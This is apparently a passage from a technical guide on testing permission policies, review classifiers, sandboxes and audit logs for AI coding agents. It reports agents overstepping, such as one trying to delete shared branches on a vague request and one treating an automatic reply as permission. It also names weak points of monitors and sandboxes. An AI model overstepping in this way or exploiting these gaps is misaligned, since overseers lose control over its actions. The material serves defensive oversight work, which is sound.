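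NVIDIA argues that reviewing models give only limited protection against deliberate manipulation, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Guardian, its reviewing model. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Guardian offers no guarantee and doesn't review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### Can the reviewer share the agent's mistake?

A model that writes a policy or reviews an action can misread the instruction in the same way the agent did. Anthropic's analysis of the classifier's misses suggests that this is the main weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a forced push.

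Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier keeps the agent from persuading it to approve an action, but doesn't help if both models misunderstand the user in the same way.

A reviewer with stricter instructions can disagree with the agent. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case based on a real incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier is meant to block this because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the local copies.

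The evidence favours dividing decisions between people and models. A model is better than a tired person at spotting a dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones. But neither that model nor the agent has access to what Ana meant by "old", so that question should go to her. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

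Anthropic likewise concedes that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier is arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* goes further and requires human approval for every action that changes state, at least in the first phase of its design. Requiring approval for each file edit would probably recreate the fatigue that Anthropic measured.

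### What happens when nobody is there?

If Ana schedules the clean-up for the middle of the night, the same request for approval can have quite different results:

| Set-up | What happens to an action that needs approval |
|---|---|
| OpenCode without a user interface | The runtime refuses it |
| Claude Code's background helpers | The runtime refuses it wherever it would have shown a prompt |
| Claude Code in auto mode without a user interface | The classifier decides, and repeated refusals end the run |
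| Codex with Auto-review | Guardian decides, and repeated refusals end the turn |
| Codex with approvals turned off | The agent can't ask, so whatever the sandbox blocks fails |
| Gemini CLI in its "YOLO" mode | The runtime approves it |

Gemini CLI's mode is for automated scripts, where it keeps a job from waiting forever for an answer. It is reasonable only inside a sandbox that holds nothing of value.

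An automatic reply should not count as a decision. In AISI's tests, Astra sometimes treated an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement as permission. If nobody can answer, the runtime should refuse the request and report clearly that nobody was available.

Refusing doesn't have to end the whole job. The agent can finish the steps that the policy allows and leave the rest for the morning:

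```
done:     installed PyYAML at its locked version
          ran make test (one test failed: module missing)
waiting:  move build/cache/2024 to the trash
              (unchanged for 60 days)
          install the package for the missing module
              (not in the lock file)
status:   incomplete
```

The run should report that it is incomplete, so that nobody thinks the clean-up finished when a question was skipped. When Ana approves the move, her approval should cover the folder as the report described it. If a colleague has added files since the report, the runtime should ask her again.

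## How can a policy be checked before it is relied on?

A policy can fail even if it loads without an error. The rules may permit something their author meant to forbid, the runtime may not enforce them, or the agent may do damage through actions the rules allow. Ana can check the rules without starting an agent, but to check enforcement she has to attempt forbidden actions and see whether anything stops them. She has to run the agent many times to check its behaviour, because a model can choose differently each time.

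### Examples inside a rule file

OpenAI recommends using the `match` and `not_match` examples in a Codex rule to catch mistakes before the rule takes effect. Suppose Ana wants to forbid every push and writes:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    match = ["git push origin main", "git -C app push"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

When Codex loads the file, the second `match` example fails because the word after `git` is `-C`. Ana learns that her rule misses some pushes, but only because she thought of that option.

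The same rule has a worse mistake that the examples can't reveal. Ana left out the decision, which defaults to "allow", so an ordinary push would run outside the sandbox without a prompt. The examples test which commands match the rule, but not what Codex does with them. If Ana deletes the failing example, the file loads and the rule does the opposite of what she wanted.

`codex execpolicy check` takes a command and one or more rule files, then reports which rules match and the strictest decision among them. It's also useful for checking rules that Codex suggests during an approval request, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully. But it checks only the rules, so it can't show what a command such as `make test` will do or whether the sandbox works.

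### Checking Cedar policies against a schema

Cedar's validator can find some mistakes without any examples by comparing each policy with a schema. The schema lists an application's object types, their attributes and the actions that apply to them. According to Cedar's documentation, the validator detects errors including misspelt actions and attributes, actions applied to the wrong type of object, and comparisons between text and numbers. It also warns about conditions that can never be true.

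Without validation, a prohibition on `Action::"trsh"` would simply never match, and nobody might notice until a release was in the trash.

The validator can also catch the faulty prohibition from the clean-up example, which Cedar skipped when a folder had no `isRelease` attribute. If the schema marks that attribute as optional, the validator reports an error until the author adds a check that it exists.

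If the schema marks the attribute as required, the faulty rule passes validation. By default, Cedar relies on the application to send data that fits the schema, so a folder without the attribute could still cause an error and make Cedar skip the prohibition. Cedar has separate tools for checking requests and data, and a team that depends on prohibitions should use them.

Cedar's developers have proved that a valid policy can't cause most kinds of error, provided that the requests and data fit the schema. With the default settings, errors can still occur when a sum is too large for Cedar's number format or an object is missing from the data. A missing object could affect the clean-up if a build creates a folder and the application hasn't yet added it to Cedar's data.

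An agent's schema has to be updated when its tools change. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a toolkit that generates the schema from the agent's tool definitions. If a policy contains `deleet_record` instead of `delete_record`, the toolkit raises an error during setup. When someone changes the policy of a running agent, the toolkit validates the new version before applying it and keeps the old one if validation fails.

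Validation can't tell whether a valid rule is the right one. The toolkit's documentation gives this limit on emails:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.session.call_count < 5 };
```

According to the documentation, this rule permits four emails and refuses the fifth. But the documentation also says that the counter includes only successful calls. If so, the counter is at 4 when the agent tries to send the fifth email, and the rule should permit it. The validator accepts the rule either way, so the quickest way to find out whether the fifth email is refused is to send five test emails.

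### Comparing two versions of a policy

Cedar's automated analysis covers every possible request. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, the same kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies. The solver can look for a request *q* on which an old and a new version disagree:

allow(*old*, *q*) ≠ allow(*new*, *q*)

The author can examine any request that one version of the policy allows and the other denies. If no such request exists, the two versions grant exactly the same permissions. *Cedar* (2024), a paper by the Cedar language's developers, gives this comparison as a way to confirm that reorganising a set of policies hasn't changed what they permit.

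This comparison doesn't show that either version is right. If the old policy let the agent trash releases, a faithful rewrite will too. Ana could instead have the solver look for any permitted request to trash a folder marked as a release, though the result would cover only the releases that somebody had marked.

The methods find different mistakes:

| Mistake | Example requests | Validation | Comparison of versions |
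|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt action | If an example covers it | Found | If the old version had it right |
| No check for an optional attribute | If an example omits the attribute | Found | If the old version had the check |
| New version permits more than the old one | If an example covers it | Not found | Found |
| Both versions permit too much | If an example covers it | Not found | Not found |
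| Nobody marked a folder as a release | Not found | Not found | Not found |

### Does the sandbox enforce the rules?

GitLab's December 2026 guide, *How to verify your GitLab Duo Agent Platform sandbox rules*, includes a ready-made test of whether the rules are enforced. The platform runs agent jobs, called flows, on a machine called a runner and confines them with Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

The test flow, Sandbox Probe, tries permitted and forbidden actions and prints the expected and actual results side by side. The agent only runs two scripts and posts their output, so the test doesn't depend on a model's judgement to choose the checks or interpret the results.

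One script makes 14 checks. It compares the sandbox's settings with the expected ones, tries to write to permitted and protected folders, and contacts five domains. GitLab ran the probe in two modes. In flexible mode, a project can add domains to the allowlist that its administrators set, while in strict mode the platform ignores these additions. The network results were:

| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Reason |
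|---|---|---|---|
| `gitlab.com` | Allowed | Allowed | Always permitted |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed | Allowed | On GitLab's recommended list |
| `pypi.org` | Blocked | Blocked | On the project's denylist |
| `example.com` | Allowed | Blocked | On the project's allowlist |
| `httpbin.org` | Blocked | Blocked | On no list |

All 14 results matched expectations in both modes. `pypi.org` is also on the recommended list, so blocking it shows that a refusal overrides a permission, and `httpbin.org` tests the default.

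The write tests are also well designed. A forbidden action is a useful test only if it would succeed without the boundary. The flow runs under the administrator account, which ordinary file permissions wouldn't stop, so if a write is blocked, the sandbox probably blocked it. The probe can't test the rule against reading `~/.ssh`, however, because the default image (the set of files and programs the flow starts with) has no such folder. The probe also doesn't cover private network addresses, because traffic to them bypasses the proxy.

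### When the sandbox doesn't start

A flow can also run without a sandbox. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox works only if the image includes its runtime and the job can create the namespaces the runtime needs. If either condition fails, the flow continues unprotected by default. The log shows a warning, but the job can finish normally and contact any address the runner can reach. The first line of the probe's report therefore shows whether the sandbox was active.

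In GitLab 19.6 and later, administrators and top-level group owners can turn on "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". If the sandbox is unavailable, the job then fails instead of continuing without it. Individual projects can't turn the setting off.

The setting looks for a command named `srt`. If a project uses its own image or a setup script, the project controls which program has that name, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation. According to GitLab's *security considerations*, the setup script also runs outside the sandbox, with the credentials of whoever started the flow.

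GitLab recommends that security reviewers approve every change to the file that specifies the image and the setup script. A firewall on the runner's host adds a limit that the project can't change. The probe is a better test than looking for a program's name, because it attempts a forbidden write, but its result applies only to the configuration it ran in.

A system can also handle one kind of failure safely but leave a different gap. Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools if the service that looks up its rules keeps failing. But if the service works and no rule covers a tool, the agent may always use that tool. Ana should therefore test what happens when the lookup keeps failing and when no rule covers a tool.

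### How much do 60 clean runs show?

The enforcement tests use scripts because an agent that never tries to delete a release doesn't test whether the sandbox would prevent the deletion. To test the agent's behaviour, Ana gives it the real instruction and counts every attempt to break a rule, including those the runtime blocks.

She should judge each run by its tool calls and the files on the disk. GitLab's *Testing AI features* similarly advises checking controlled elements rather than model-generated text. If the agent reports that it left the releases alone, she should still check that they are there.

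Suppose that each run breaks a rule with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 runs, this gives about 4.9%. (The two-sided interval used earlier for Zhang's seven episodes would put the upper limit at 6.0%.) The bound falls slowly as the number of clean runs grows:

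| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true violation rate were 1%, all 60 runs would be clean 55% of the time. If it were 4.9% and Ana ran the clean-up every week, the chance of at least one violation in a year would be about 93%. Sixty runs can therefore reveal a common problem, but 60 clean runs aren't enough to justify removing the protection from the release folder.

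One violation in 60 runs raises the bound to about 7.7%. If Ana then changes the prompt to fix the problem, she has a new set-up and has to start counting again.

The calculation also requires each run to start with a fresh copy of the project, with no saved approvals or notes from earlier runs. A run counts only if the agent had a chance to break the rule. If 40 of the 60 runs stopped at a failed test before the agent reached the deletion, only the other 20 provide evidence about deletion, and the bound is 13.9%.

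Even a low bound applies only to the conditions Ana tested. Sixty runs with a clear request and a tidy project don't show what happens if the request is vaguer, the release list is missing or a file contains a planted instruction. Each of these conditions needs its own runs. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### A test table for two runtimes

To check enforcement, Ana can try the same eight cases in Claude Code and Codex. She uses a disposable copy of the project that contains a dummy release and a trash folder. In both runtimes, the sandbox is on, `build/release` is read-only and the proxy lists only the company's package server.

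| Case | Expected result in both | Control in Claude Code | Control in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletion, permitted:** move `build/cache/2024` to the trash | Asks, then moves it after "yes" | "Ask" rule | "Prompt" rule |
| **Deletion, forbidden:** delete the dummy release | The release is still there | `Edit` deny rule and sandbox | Sandbox |
| **Tests, permitted:** run `make test` | The tests finish | Allow rule and sandbox | Sandbox |
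| **Tests, forbidden:** run a test that overwrites the dummy release | The write fails | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| **Installation, permitted:** install the locked PyYAML in `.venv` | `.venv` contains the locked version | Allow rule and sandbox | Sandbox |
| **Installation, forbidden:** install it in Ana's home folder | The home folder is unchanged | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| **Network, permitted:** download PyYAML from the company's server | The file arrives | Proxy allowlist | Proxy allowlist |
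| **Network, forbidden:** contact a test server that isn't listed | The test server receives nothing | Proxy allowlist | Proxy allowlist |

Ana should first confirm that the forbidden actions succeed with the boundary off, in a virtual machine that holds nothing of value. Otherwise, an action that fails because of a misspelt path could look as if the boundary had blocked it. She should then try each forbidden action with the boundary on, by every route the agent has, such as the shell, the editing tool and any hooks, because a single unblocked route is enough to get past the boundary.

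The first case needs another check in Codex, because a command Ana approves there might run outside the sandbox. She should approve a move that includes the dummy release and see whether the release stays in place.

The network cases apply while the agent downloads packages. During the tests and the installation, even the permitted download should fail, because the policy gives those steps no network access.

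Tests should run in the same mode as the real work. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that the company's command-line agent approves tool calls automatically in headless mode, which runs without a user interface. A tool call that correctly requires approval in an interactive test could therefore run without it in an overnight headless run.

### When to repeat the tests

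Barbaste and colleagues compared eight runtimes in April and again in July 2026, and had to substantially revise three of their earlier observations. Results can go out of date just as quickly. What to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model | The repeated runs and the eight cases, since some runtimes give different models different tools |
| Runtime | Everything |
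| Tool server | Rule checks, schema validation, cases that use its tools and the repeated runs |
| Operating system | All eight cases |
| Policy or schema | Rule checks and all eight cases |

Testing that permitted actions work is as important as testing that forbidden ones are blocked. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an incident in June in which a change to the default configuration stopped flows from starting when the sandbox was on. The sandbox's proxy didn't support a type of connection that the new configuration used. Tests that covered only forbidden actions would still have passed, because the flows never started and so couldn't take any of those actions.

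### What the logs must record

Tests can't cover everything, so Ana also needs enough information to reconstruct a real run. GitLab's *AI Governance* describes an audit trail that records the developer's prompt, the model, the tools it called, the MCP servers it used and the project it changed. Users can download an unalterable copy of a session.

For the clean-up, the log should also show which rule applied and whether the sandbox was active. An entry could look like this:

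```
run        cleanup-147, started by ana
request    "clear out the old build files, ..."
versions   model, runtime, tool server, policy and
           operating system
call       trash /Users/ana/project/build/cache/2024
decision   ask, under the rule for old builds
approval   yes, from ana, who saw the path and date
sandbox    active
result     moved 214 files
```

The runtime should log refused calls in the same way, along with the rule that caused each refusal. GitLab's proxy returns `blocked-by-allowlist` for every blocked domain, even one on the denylist, so Ana can't tell from that message alone which list to correct.

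The log should record the destination and amount of data sent for each network connection, and the version, source and checksum of each installed package. These details can include passwords, so the runtime should remove secrets before saving the details. It should keep the log outside the sandbox, where neither the agent nor any program the agent starts can change it.
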